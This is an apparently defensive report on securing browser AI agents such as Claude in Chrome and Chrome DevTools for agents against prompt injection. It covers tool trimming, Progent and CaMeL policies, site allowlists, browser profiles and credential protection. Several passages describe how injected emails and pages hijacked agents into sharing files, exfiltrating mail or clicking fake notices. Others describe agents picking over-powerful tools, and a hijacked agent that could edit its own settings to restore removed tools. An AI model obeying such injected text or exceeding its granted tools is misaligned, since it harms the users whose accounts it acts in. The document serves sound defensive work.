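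Those tests involved coding, not browsing, and the safeguarded results used only probes, without the action classifier. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's advantages highly permissive because that attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk that someone notices. This objection is fair for an organisation with an unusual internal system, but weaker for a common task in a popular product. Anyone with a paid plan can install Claude in Chrome and practise against their own inbox, where nobody will raise an alarm.

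The September browser test doesn't measure this kind of persistence, because Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. The test shows that the newer models and safeguards stop attacks that worked on an older model. It provides less evidence about attacks tuned against the current classifier. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

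### How far to rely on soft guardrails

Anthropic's case for general release rests on layered defenses. Training makes the model resist more attacks, probes catch some of the rest, and the classifier blocks harmful actions resulting from attacks that both missed. The company says its results made it confident enough to release the extension widely, but also that these measures "cannot eliminate" the risk.

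In its guidance, Google considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself because language models are probabilistic. It still recommends classifiers and critics, along with limits outside the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Zenity is more dismissive of soft guardrails, accepting that they may help but calling them "no match for a proficient attacker". Its account takeovers support this for the version it tested, but don't give a success rate to compare with Anthropic's.

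Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* on the day Anthropic announced the figure. Willison expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be fatally flawed. The fall to 0.3% or less addresses the complaint about that number, but not the broader argument that without completely reliable protection it is hard to see how releasing such agents could be a good idea. Willison also doubts that ordinary users can make good decisions about the risk, which applies to approval prompts as much as to the choice to install the extension.

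None of the four thinks the model can be made perfectly safe. They differ over how much risk is acceptable, which depends on what a successful attacker would reach. A 0.3% failure rate may be tolerable for an agent that reads public pages in a browser with no logins, but it could be far too high for one that can run scripts in a finance director's mailbox. Willison's demand for complete reliability is reasonable where one successful attack would be disastrous, and only hard limits can prevent a successful attack from doing that much damage.

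## Cutting the tool set to what the task needs

Removing a tool is the simplest hard limit, and it follows the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes this among its design principles for shared computers, saying that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage that a bug or an attacker can cause through a program.

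Browser agents can easily violate two more of their principles. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, not only the first. Fail-safe defaults mean access is denied until someone grants it. When a user clicks "Allow all for this website", one check replaces many later ones. If a tool package switches on new features by default, an update can give the agent a capability nobody approved.

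### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so staff gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write over the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

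According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until staff added the licence.

In Zenity's email attack, Claude played the same role as Tymshare's compiler. A stranger named the target in an email, and Claude acted with the authority of the user's login. Google's server accepted the sharing requests because they carried a valid cookie, much as Tymshare's operating system accepted the compiler's licence. An agent's ability to read email can likewise be harmless until someone adds a login or a script tool.

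Tymshare tried adding rules about which files a program could open. The rules eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each change either opened a hole or broke a legitimate program. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may use a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for one output file, and the compiler would use that ticket instead of its own authority to write the output. The user could not have supplied a ticket for the billing file.

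Browser agents can't fully work this way, because a login cookie usually covers the whole account. But a tool that returns only the total of one chosen invoice comes fairly close, since it gives an attacker almost nothing to redirect. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent's whole tool list. It treats every visible tool as authority the agent already holds, and argues that software should show the agent high-risk tools only when the task requires them.

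Unneeded tools cause problems even without an attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Models do this more often after a temporary failure, according to earlier research described in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). A browser agent might therefore run a script when a click fails because a page is slow. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests two ways to discourage overuse, system prompt instructions and extra training. Neither blocks access to the tools, so removing those the task doesn't need is a more reliable safeguard.

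### OWASP's remedies in a browser

OWASP lists eight ways to prevent excessive agency. They were written for AI applications in general, and some suit a browser better than others:

| OWASP's remedy | What it could mean for a browser agent |
|---|---|
| Minimise the number of tools | Someone who wants email summaries gets no network, console or memory tools |
| Minimise what each tool does | A network reader returns the status of each request but no headers or bodies |
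| Avoid open-ended tools | Tools with fixed jobs replace the script tool |
| Minimise permissions on other systems | The agent uses an account that can view invoices but not edit them |
| Act in the user's own context | The login already ensures this, but rarely with the minimum access OWASP also asks for |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | The user confirms before anything is sent, shared or deleted |
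| Check every request outside the model | The site or an intermediary tests each request against a policy |
| Clean inputs and outputs | Code strips tokens from tool results before the model sees them |

Open-ended tools deserve the most attention. In OWASP's example, an application needs to write a file, and its developer gives it a tool for running shell commands, which lets it run any other command too. A tool that only writes files would do the job with far less risk. A page-script tool is the browser's equivalent of the shell, so removing other tools achieves little while it remains.

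OWASP also suggests limiting how fast an assistant can send mail, which would reduce the damage without preventing the attack. For a browser agent, the limit would have to be on the mail server, because a limit on tool calls would not stop a script that sends many messages in one call.

### A procedure for cutting tools

An operator can apply these principles in five steps.

1. **List the tasks.** "Help with web development" is too vague to rule anything out. "Find out why the sign-up button does nothing" is specific enough. The list should come from what people actually ask the agent to do, and tools that someone tried once and abandoned should go. OWASP gives leftover plug-ins as a common example of excessive functionality.
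2. **Name the narrowest tool for each task.** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several questions that help here: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the one it has chosen, which inputs it may supply, and how much data comes back. A tool can be narrow in its inputs and still return far too much.
3. **Replace general tools with specific ones.** If developers use the script tool mostly to look for errors, they can have a "read page errors" tool instead.
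4. **Grant whatever is left for one task and a limited time.** A developer who needs page script for an afternoon should not still have it next month.
5. **Enforce the result outside the model.** The software that runs the tools should refuse a call that isn't allowed, whatever reason the model gives.

For an invented company, the second and third steps might produce this:

| Task | Narrowest suitable tool | What the agent can do without |
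|---|---|---|
| Find out why a sign-up button does nothing | Read page errors | Page script, request headers and bodies |
| Find a request that fails | List the status and path of each request, without query strings | Headers, bodies and memory snapshots |
| Compare an invoice with a purchase order | Read the text of the open page | Clicking, typing, page script |
| Find out why a page scrolls sideways | Measure the elements on the page | Scripts of the agent's choosing |

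A "read page errors" tool might accept two inputs, a tab and a maximum number of messages. Ordinary code would collect the errors and remove query strings from any addresses in them. The tool for measuring elements would probably run a script internally, which is acceptable because a developer wrote the script in advance and the model can't change it. Output from a narrow reading tool can still bring injected instructions into the conversation, but the attacker can do less with them.

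Chrome DevTools for agents has a feature that could supply such tools. According to Chrome for Developers' *Unlock runtime insights*, a site's developers can define tools in the page itself, and the package checks the agent's inputs against each tool's definition. A development team could define a tool that returns a single measurement from its own application. The feature suits pages the team controls, because a hostile page could also define tools. The agent can also call these tools through the general script tool, so adding them achieves little unless the operator removes the script tool.

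### Chrome DevTools for agents, default and trimmed

Google lets operators trim the package with settings that it reads at start-up. Suppose a developer wants an agent to investigate the sign-up button. It needs to open the page, fill in the form, take screenshots and read the console. The developer could change the defaults as follows:

| Capability | Default | Trimmed | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
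| Opening pages, clicking and typing | On | On | No change |
| Screenshots and console messages | On | On | No change |
| Running scripts | On | Off | `--javascriptEvaluation=false` |
| Listing and opening network requests | On | Off | `--categoryNetwork=false` |
| Memory tools | Category on, debugging option off | Off | `--categoryMemory=false` |
| Performance recordings | On | Off | `--categoryPerformance=false` |
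| Simulating phones and slow connections | On | On | No change, since removing it gains little |
| Installing and managing extensions | Off | Off | Leave `--categoryExtensions` off |
| Tools defined by the page | Off | Off | Leave `--categoryExperimentalThirdParty` off |

In the configuration file, the trimmed version would look like this, with a version number that the developer has tested in place of the capitals:

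```json
"args": [
  "-y",
  "chrome-devtools-mcp@TESTED-VERSION",
  "--javascriptEvaluation=false",
  "--categoryNetwork=false",
  "--categoryMemory=false",
  "--categoryPerformance=false"
]
```

The JavaScript setting removes the script tool, turns off `initScript`, an input that lets the agent supply a script when opening a page, and blocks addresses that begin with `javascript:`, `data:` or `vbscript:`. A `javascript:` address contains code instead of a location, and a `data:` address can contain a whole page, including its scripts. Otherwise, an agent without the script tool could still run code through the navigation tool. An operator removing tools from a different product should check for similar routes, because everything a tool's inputs can do may not be obvious from its name.

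An agent may still be able to run code without a dedicated script tool. It could type code into a website that runs it, such as an online notebook. A coding agent could also add a script to the application it is building and then open the application in the browser. That script runs in the application's own origin, so it would not normally have access to the user's mail.

**The network setting** removes the tools that list requests and open their headers and bodies. Header redaction, described earlier, is a weaker alternative for developers who need to see the requests. In the sign-up example, removing the tools may hinder debugging less than expected, because the console will probably report the failed request too.

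Turning off the whole debugging category would remove too much. In a copy of the tool list that Glama stored in February 2026, the category includes the console and screenshot tools as well as the script tool, so the agent would no longer be able to see the errors it is supposed to find. The JavaScript setting removes only the ability to run code.

The slim mode has the opposite problem, because it keeps the script tool. Combining `--slim` with `--javascriptEvaluation=false` should leave only navigation and screenshots. That would suit an agent that checks how public pages look, though the agent couldn't click anything. Google's guide doesn't describe the combination, so an operator should check the resulting tool list.

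Operators also need to check the tool list after each update. Google's June 2026 announcement, *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 150)*, listed `--experimentalMemory` as the setting for the new memory tools. The current guide instead lists only the two memory settings described earlier, one of which is on by default. A configuration that exposed few tools in May could now expose more, even if no one edited it. If the software that connects the model to the package can also keep a list of permitted tools, that list is the safer control, because new tools stay blocked until someone adds them.

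The settings are a hard limit only if the agent can't change them. They are in a file on the developer's computer, and a coding agent may have permission to edit files there. A hijacked agent could then restore the removed tools at the next restart. The operator can prevent this by making the file read-only for the account the agent runs under.

### Permission by site or by tool

When Hand examined the Claude in Chrome extension in March 2026, its permissions were "per-domain, not per-tool". A user who clicked "allow" so that Claude could read a page therefore also allowed it to use every other tool on that site, including the one that runs code in the page.

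Anthropic now lets users allow either one action or all actions on a website, but it still appears to offer no lasting permission for a particular tool, since its permissions guide lists none. Even after a user has allowed all actions on a site, Claude must ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. These exceptions are useful, but they don't cover running a script.

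Administrators have no listed switch for individual tools either. According to Anthropic's guide for Team and Enterprise plans, they can turn the extension on or off for the whole organisation and control which sites Claude may use. Enterprise organisations with custom roles can also grant or withhold the extension by role. Such an organisation could therefore give the browser agent to its developers and not to its accounts department, but it couldn't give the accounts department the agent without page-script access. An operator who runs the extension through Claude Code could check whether Claude Code's permission rules can block a single browser tool.

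Google's package, by contrast, lets an operator remove page script, but the setting applies to every site the agent visits. Most developers need to allow scripts only on the application they are building, and neither product's permission settings can express that rule directly. A developer can approximate it with two configurations of Google's package. One would allow scripts and reach only the application, in a browser with no other logins. The other would have no script tool and could visit more sites.

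OpenAI's assurance that its agent couldn't run code in the browser applied to Atlas, which has since closed. Anyone considering another OpenAI browser agent should ask whether it has the same restriction and try the harmless background-colour test described earlier.

### Progent's rules for each tool call

Choosing tools by hand works for a short list of known tasks. But some assistants might be asked to do anything, so several research groups have tried to work out the right permissions for each request automatically.

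*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker holds a policy, a list of rules about tool names and their inputs. One rule might allow the agent to send a Slack message, but only to Alice. Ordinary code compares every call with the rules (complete mediation) and blocks any call that no rule allows (fail-safe defaults).

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside. In the researchers' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes a tighter policy that permits messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains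 an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the checker blocks the call, and the agent finishes the summary.

The model that updates the policy reads untrusted text, so an attacker may fool it too. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, it takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be met, makes the comparison without a language model.

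Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while reading text that contains injections:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

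On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but Progent also helped models that were already better at resisting injections. It reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The researchers compared Progent with a simpler defence that picks the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest. The simpler defence blocked fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it could only allow or remove a whole tool. The start-up settings in Google's package have the same limitation. Rules about inputs would not make the script tool safe, though, because software can't reliably tell safe scripts from harmful ones.

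Progent also doesn't yet suit agents that work by clicking. A rule can limit the recipient in a tool that sends email, but a click specifies only a screen position, which might hold "Save" on one page and "Delete" on the next. Shi and colleagues suggest that future policies could restrict clicks to part of the screen. Progent can run as a separate intermediary without changes to the agent, but then calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through it. That setup probably wouldn't work for Claude in Chrome, whose browser tools are part of the extension.

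### CaMeL's fixed plans

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). A second model reads emails and web pages, but it can only return values for the program to use. The software also labels data from untrusted sources. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). A policy could, for example, stop the agent from sending the contents of a private file to an address taken from a web page. *CaMeLoT* builds on this design by using formal logic to check plans before they run.

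This is hard to do in a browser, where an agent normally looks at the screen before deciding each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for what the agent might find, such as one for a page with a cookie notice and another for a page without one. A separate model looks at the screen and reports which case applies, and the program follows the matching branch. Plans for these tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for the office tasks in AgentDojo.

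Fixed plans made the agent much less capable. Foerster and colleagues tested them on 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The agent completed 28% of the tasks on the first attempt, and 57% when it had five attempts and any success counted. Real users wouldn't always know which attempt had worked, and repeating a task such as paying a bill could do harm. The choice of planning model affected the results most, so newer models may write better plans.

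In return, an injection can't add an action that the plan doesn't contain. But an attacker can still mislead the model that reads the screen. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent followed the plan's branch for dismissing cookie notices and clicked the fake one, which took it to a site the attacker controlled. The extra checks they tried didn't reliably stop this. They also left out CaMeL's data policies, because those policies depend on tools with clear meanings and a click doesn't have a clear meaning.

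CeLLMate, a design for browser agents, applies rules to the web requests that leave the browser. A request to share a file is recognisable whether a click or a script produced it, so a check on requests could cover both. Someone would still have to write rules for each site's requests.

### Estimating what a task needs

Newer research focuses on predicting which permissions a task needs before it starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan trained a small model on 500 sample tasks to predict the permissions each task needs, then tested it on another 100. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced exposure, weighted by each permission's risk, by 27.9%. Adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

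That model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it granted unnecessary permissions more often. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must have a precision of at least 0.90 and withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met that standard at any setting. The 84.4% also slightly overstates the benefit, because it includes permissions the model wrongly removed.

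*PRISM* (November 2026) withholds tools from an agent, checks whether the task still succeeds, and uses the results to predict which tools are necessary. It cut the permissions for each role by 78.3%. Its measure of how much a compromised agent could affect fell from 100% with full permissions to 15.9%, while the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. An operator can use the same method on a small scale by removing a tool in a test environment, running the usual tasks, and restoring the tool only if a task fails.

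Noyan's and PRISM's exposure figures measure what an agent could reach, so they aren't comparable with Progent's attack success rates. They do suggest that most agents have far more access than a typical task requires. However, software that estimates permissions tightly enough to reduce that access meaningfully will also block some legitimate work.

### What the cuts cost

Developers lose the most from these limits. Some faults can't be found without running a script, and a developer who has to restart the agent to get the script tool back may decide to leave it on permanently. A separate debugging configuration with dummy data makes leaving it on less tempting. For a fault that appears only on the live site, the agent can suggest a script for the developer to read and run by hand. This is slower, and it is safe only if the developer understands the code, since a hijacked agent could suggest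 a harmful script. But the developer can remove any tokens from the result before giving it to the agent.

Detailed policies are also hard to write correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on this point, since its guarantees are only as good as its rules, and Tymshare's fourteen conditions suggest the problem is old. The objection applies more to rules about inputs than to removing tools, because "no page script" is easy to understand and quick to test. An organisation could start by removing tools, then write detailed rules only for the few that send, share or delete things.

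Needs that appear partway through a task are the hardest case, because a hijacked agent may make the same request as an uncompromised one. An agent may reasonably request the script tool after finding an unexpected error, but a hostile page may also lead it to make that request, with an equally good explanation. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so the number of interruptions may be tolerable. But those tasks were simpler than most browser work, and people who see few prompts can still approve a request they should reject.

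The person approving a request for an extra tool should judge it by the original task and disregard the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have written. Summarising email, for instance, never requires page script, however the agent describes the problem. If the request makes sense, the safest way to grant it is to start a new session with the extra tool and open only the page that needs it. The new conversation contains none of the text the agent read before it asked.

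## Limiting the sites, logins and credentials in the session

A developer who has removed every tool the task doesn't need may still need page-script access, for example to debug an invoicing dashboard that shows a wrong total only to logged-in users. The operator then has to limit which accounts are open in the browser, which sites the agent may visit, and which credentials it handles.

Logins are the best thing to limit first because, whatever the model outputs, a script can't read a mailbox that the browser isn't logged in to.

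### Choosing a profile

A browser profile is one set of cookies, site data, history, saved passwords and extensions. An operator can choose between roughly four arrangements:

| Session | Logins the agent starts with | What stays in the browser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | Everything the user is logged in to | Everything |
| Separate profile | Only what someone has logged in to there | Those logins, until they expire |
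| Temporary profile | Normally none | Nothing, because the software deletes the profile |
| Logged-out session in any profile | None, and nobody adds one | No logins |

Chrome DevTools for agents uses a separate profile by default and, according to Google's configuration guide, keeps it in a fixed folder, so logins may still work days later. If a developer has checked personal email in that profile, the agent may have access to the mailbox during later tasks. The `--isolated` setting avoids this by creating a temporary profile and deleting it when the browser closes.

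Deleting a profile removes the browser's copy of a session cookie, but it doesn't end the session on the website. A cookie that an attacker has already copied keeps working until it expires or the site revokes it. The user should therefore log out before closing the browser.

A temporary browser profile can still contain the user's logins. For example, agent-browser, a command-line browser tool for AI agents, can copy an existing Chrome profile into a temporary folder to keep the user logged in. A reviewer should open a few services in the agent's browser and see whether a login page appears.

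Single sign-on can also undo the separation. According to W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft from the body that sets web standards, most login services don't ask for a password if the user is already logged in. If a developer uses a staff account to open one dashboard in a clean profile, the agent may therefore be able to access every other application behind the same login service just by visiting it.

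Anthropic recommends a separate profile and strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for work accounts that contain sensitive company data. This advice is hard to reconcile with its promotion of the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals. An operator who follows the advice strictly will rule out many of those uses.

Even a logged-out browser may be able to open services running on the same computer and, if it is on the company's network, internal pages that require no login. An operator can remove that access only by restricting the network connection or moving the browser to another machine.

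### Why Chrome 136 closed the everyday profile to debuggers

Google introduced App-Bound Encryption in 2024 to make it harder for malicious programs to steal Chrome's cookies. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that account hijacking through cookie theft then fell substantially, but that attackers increasingly used Chrome's remote debugging feature to steal the cookies instead.

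Chrome 136 ignores the command-line switches for remote debugging when they apply to the default data directory, the folder that holds the user's everyday profiles. To use them, a developer has to name a different directory, which has its own encryption key. Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser for automated work, still accepts the switches, so it is better not to log in to real accounts there.

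The rule protects one folder, but users can put valuable logins in another. *Javascript Debugger*, a support page from the programming-tool maker JetBrains, advises people who miss their extensions and settings to keep their preferred Chrome data in a custom directory. Anyone who logs in to their usual accounts in that directory exposes those accounts again.

### The approval-based connection

In December 2025 Google introduced the auto-connect option mentioned earlier, which gave coding agents a supported way to connect to the everyday profile again. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes the steps. The user first enables remote debugging, which is off by default, on a Chrome settings page. Chrome then shows its approval dialog for each connection.

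Approvals end when the software disconnects or the browser restarts. Developers have asked Google to remember approvals, but according to *When your user is an AI agent*, the Chrome team replied that it knew of no simple way to do so without giving any program on the machine easy access to the user's data.

These steps reasonably address the problem Harris describes, because a malicious program can no longer connect without the user noticing. They do much less against prompt injection. The user has normally approved the agent before it reads the hostile page, and Google says the approval covers the whole profile, including its browser extensions. A developer who needs one dashboard can't use the dialog to approve only that tab.

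Auto-connect is easiest to justify when a fault appears only in the everyday profile. If the fault also appears in a separate profile, the agent doesn't need to connect to the everyday one.

### Browser contexts

A browser context, such as an incognito window, is a partition within a running browser that has its own cookies and local storage. Chrome DevTools for agents can create several contexts, which lets a developer test a chat application as two users at once.

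Contexts stop two test accounts from overwriting each other's cookies, but they don't protect against an attacker. The contexts share a browser and a debugging connection, and *When your user is an AI agent* confirms that any program with that connection can list and attach to pages in all of them. According to the post, the package's developers built contexts for testing and never intended them as a security boundary.

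With a debugging connection, separating a test account from a real one requires a separate copy of Chrome with its own data directory, because several ordinary profiles can be open in the same running browser. An ordinary profile chosen from Chrome's menu is enough to separate an extension such as Claude in Chrome from the user's other logins, because the user installs the extension in that profile only.

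### Site allowlists

An allowlist names the sites an agent may use and blocks the rest. The allowlists in Claude in Chrome and Chrome DevTools for agents cover different things.

In Claude in Chrome, owners of Team and Enterprise plans can set an allowlist and a blocklist of sites for the whole organisation. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it. The same lists apply to the browser built into Anthropic's desktop app, where a user can still load a blocked page by typing its address, but Claude's tools don't work on it. Individual subscribers don't appear to have an equivalent list, so they depend more on a separate profile. According to Anthropic, they can also use the extension's settings to revoke permission for any site they have set to "always allow".

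Anthropic says its lists govern the addresses Claude can navigate to and act on, but it doesn't say whether they also govern requests that a script sends from an allowed page. This matters because the script in Zenity's email attack sent the stolen messages to Zenity's server without opening a page there. An operator can test this by having the agent run a harmless script that contacts a server the organisation controls but hasn't put on the list.

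Chrome DevTools for agents checks more of the traffic. Its `--allowedUrlPattern` setting covers the files and data that a page requests as well as the pages the agent opens. For the dashboard, the configuration might begin like this:

```json
"args": [
  "-y",
  "chrome-devtools-mcp@TESTED-VERSION",
  "--isolated",
  "--allowedUrlPattern=https://staging.example.com/*"
]
```

A list this short often breaks the page. The invented accounting site described earlier uses six hosts for its login, pages, scripts, data, live updates and files, and the list would need an entry for each. Allowing every address under `example.com` would be quicker, but it could also allow the company's mail and payroll sites.

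The setting requires Chrome 149 or later, and an operator can't combine it with the package's blocklist. When the package connects to a browser, it detaches from tabs whose addresses aren't allowed, which makes the setting especially useful with auto-connect. But the two lists are "not a complete network sandbox", according to the security policy for Chrome DevTools MCP (the package's name in its code repository). They apply to pages and other parts of the browser only while the package is attached to them.

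The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, describes similar gaps in its browser filter. Redirects, the first request from a pop-up window and some background traffic can get past the filter. The documentation recommends enforcing the rule outside the browser, either by isolating the machine's outgoing connections or by sending them through a proxy that checks each address. The Chrome package's developers likewise recommend a sandbox provided by the operating system or a virtual machine.

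### Agent Origin Sets

A fixed allowlist suits a developer who works on one application, but not someone who asks an agent to shop on one site and later book travel on another. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, which Parker describes for Gemini in Chrome, limit the agent to origins chosen separately for each task.

Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe and add them to a basket at a grocery shop. The recipe site goes into the read-only set, and the shop goes into the set where the agent can also click and type. The agent can copy the ingredients from the recipe to the shop. If a comment under the recipe contains hostile instructions to open the user's mail, the gating function should reject the mail site as irrelevant. The model also wouldn't see an advertisement that the recipe page embeds from an unrelated company.

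The design restricts where data can go as well as where it can come from, because the agent can pass what it reads only to the origins where it may act. This suits a general assistant better than one long list of approved sites, but it still depends on a model to choose the origins. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that Chrome limits an agent to origins relevant to its task, but doesn't say whether Google has added the read-only set that its first version lacked.

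### What limits on sites leave open

An allowed site can contain hostile text. Google (2026) cites user comments on an otherwise trustworthy site, and *When your user is an AI agent* adds compromised pages and advertisements. The staging version of the dashboard might display customer names copied from the live system, and any customer could have typed an instruction into the name field.

A hijacked agent can also send data out through an allowed site, such as the mail site discussed earlier or a code-hosting site where it can publish a file. An operator drawing up an allowlist should therefore check whether outsiders can write on each site and whether they can receive anything through it. Both are possible with a mailbox, but often not with a test server that holds invented data.

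Companies that use Chrome Enterprise Premium can add data-loss rules that inspect an agent's transfers and block material that looks sensitive. Berschadski also points out that an agent can't open or export anything its user isn't authorised to, but a hijacked agent does most of its damage with access the user legitimately has.

Websites may eventually be able to help by restricting which servers their own pages can contact. Google's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) announced a test of a feature that does this. It could stop a script in the page from sending data directly to an attacker. An operator would have to check that the restriction applies to scripts run through an agent's tools, and it wouldn't prevent a leak through the site's own messages or sharing functions.

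### Protecting the credentials that remain

Some task will eventually need a real login. Several measures can make that login less useful to an attacker, but most of them address either the theft of a credential or the misuse of a live session:

| Measure | Does it stop theft of the credential? | Does it stop misuse inside the live session? |
|---|---|---|
| A password manager fills in the login | Largely, for the password and one-time code, but not for the session that follows | No |
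| Narrow, short-lived token | No, but a copy does less and expires sooner | Partly, because it blocks anything outside the token's scope |
| Fresh authentication for sensitive actions | No, but a copied cookie can't complete those actions alone | Yes, for those actions only |
| Device-bound session | It doesn't stop copying, but a copied cookie soon stops working elsewhere | No |
| No login at all | Yes | Yes |

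#### Logins the agent never sees

1Password, a password manager, launched an integration with Claude on 16 July 2026, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026). When Claude reaches a login page, it requests access from 1Password. The user sees which login the request is for and approves, changes or denies the request with a fingerprint or other biometric check.

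1Password then sends the login to its own browser extension over an encrypted channel. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the password, submits the form and checks that the submission worked. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude reads the page again. The extension fills in a login only on a website saved with that login, so a hijacked agent can't make it enter the password on an imitation site.

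The protection ends at login. 1Password lists what the agent does inside the logged-in session as an accepted risk, and a page-script tool can still act in the account or read a token from local storage. 1Password also accepts the risk that any script running on the login page can see the submitted values. The protection is therefore weaker for an agent that can run scripts than for one that can only click.

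The main benefit of the 1Password integration may be that it makes an empty profile practical, because the agent can start with no logins and request one when the task calls for it. The user then has a chance to notice an unnecessary request, such as one for the payroll login during an email summary. 1Password discards the approved logins when the task ends, or after nine hours at most, but the website's own session may last longer.

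1Password's extension also hides its controls in any tab an agent is operating. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says it does this even for people who haven't set up the integration. Hiding the controls addresses the weakness behind the Comet vault attack, in which the user had left the extension unlocked. The integration is in beta, runs only on Macs and is off by default for organisations.

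#### Narrow tokens and fresh authentication

A token that can only read invoices for the next ten minutes is much less useful to an attacker than one that can administer the company's account for a month. The server rejects requests outside the token's scope, whether the attacker is working inside the session or has copied the token. For an ordinary website login, the nearest equivalent is a separate user account with a restricted role.

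Short lifetimes help only if the attacker can't get a replacement, which a script can sometimes do, as described earlier.

Fresh authentication, in which the site asks the user to confirm their identity again, can stop a page script from taking the most sensitive actions. The check should cover any action that would let an attacker keep access after the hijacked session ends.

The strength of a second check depends on where the proof comes from. An emailed code offers little protection if the agent can read the mailbox, as Zenity's account takeovers showed. A security key that the user has to touch is much better, if the user knows what the touch will approve. Neither prevents an attacker from reading data that the site shows without a second check.

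#### Device-bound sessions

Device Bound Session Credentials, a proposed web standard, makes a stolen cookie expire quickly unless the thief also has the user's device. Google released it for Windows in Chrome 146, with macOS to follow, according to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026).

When the user logs in, Chrome creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key in the computer's security hardware and sends the public key to the site. The site then issues short-lived cookies. To get a replacement, Chrome must prove that it still has the private key. An attacker who copies a cookie to another machine can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

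In the Okta breach, an attacker was using BeyondTrust's cookie within 30 minutes. A device-bound cookie might have expired by then, and almost certainly would have expired before Okta began revoking tokens more than two weeks later. Okta has since taken part in trials of the standard. Ackerman and colleagues report significantly less theft of protected sessions but don't give a figure.

A hijacked agent, however, is already on the right device. Chrome renews the cookies automatically, and the site accepts the agent's requests as it would the user's. W3C states explicitly that the standard does not aim to prevent access while the attacker is on the device.

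Each website has to add support for the protection, so an operator can't just turn it on for every service. Single sign-on needs extra work because an attacker with temporary access to the machine may be able to start a new session tied to a different key. Google is extending the standard to cover this. OAuth tokens need protection as well as cookies, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, describes a separate method called DPoP that ties these tokens to a key in a similar way.

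### Twelve services or one

Suppose the developer with the faulty dashboard is logged in to twelve services in an everyday browser profile. An attacker controls the agent, which has a page-script tool and can visit any site. The services are invented, and the last column assumes that none of them requires the user to authenticate again.

| Service | Can outsiders put text in it? | Could a script give an attacker lasting access? |
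|---|---|---|
| Work email | Yes | Yes, with a forwarding rule |
| Shared files | Yes | Yes, by sharing a folder |
| Team chat | No | Yes, by inviting a guest |
| Source code | Yes | Yes, by adding a collaborator |
| Cloud console | No | Yes, with a new access key |
| Issue tracker | Yes | No |
| Payroll | No | No |
| Customer records | Yes | No |
| Live invoicing dashboard | Yes | Yes, with a new API key |
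| Personal email | Yes | Yes, with a forwarding rule |
| Online shop | Yes | No |
| Social network | Yes | No |

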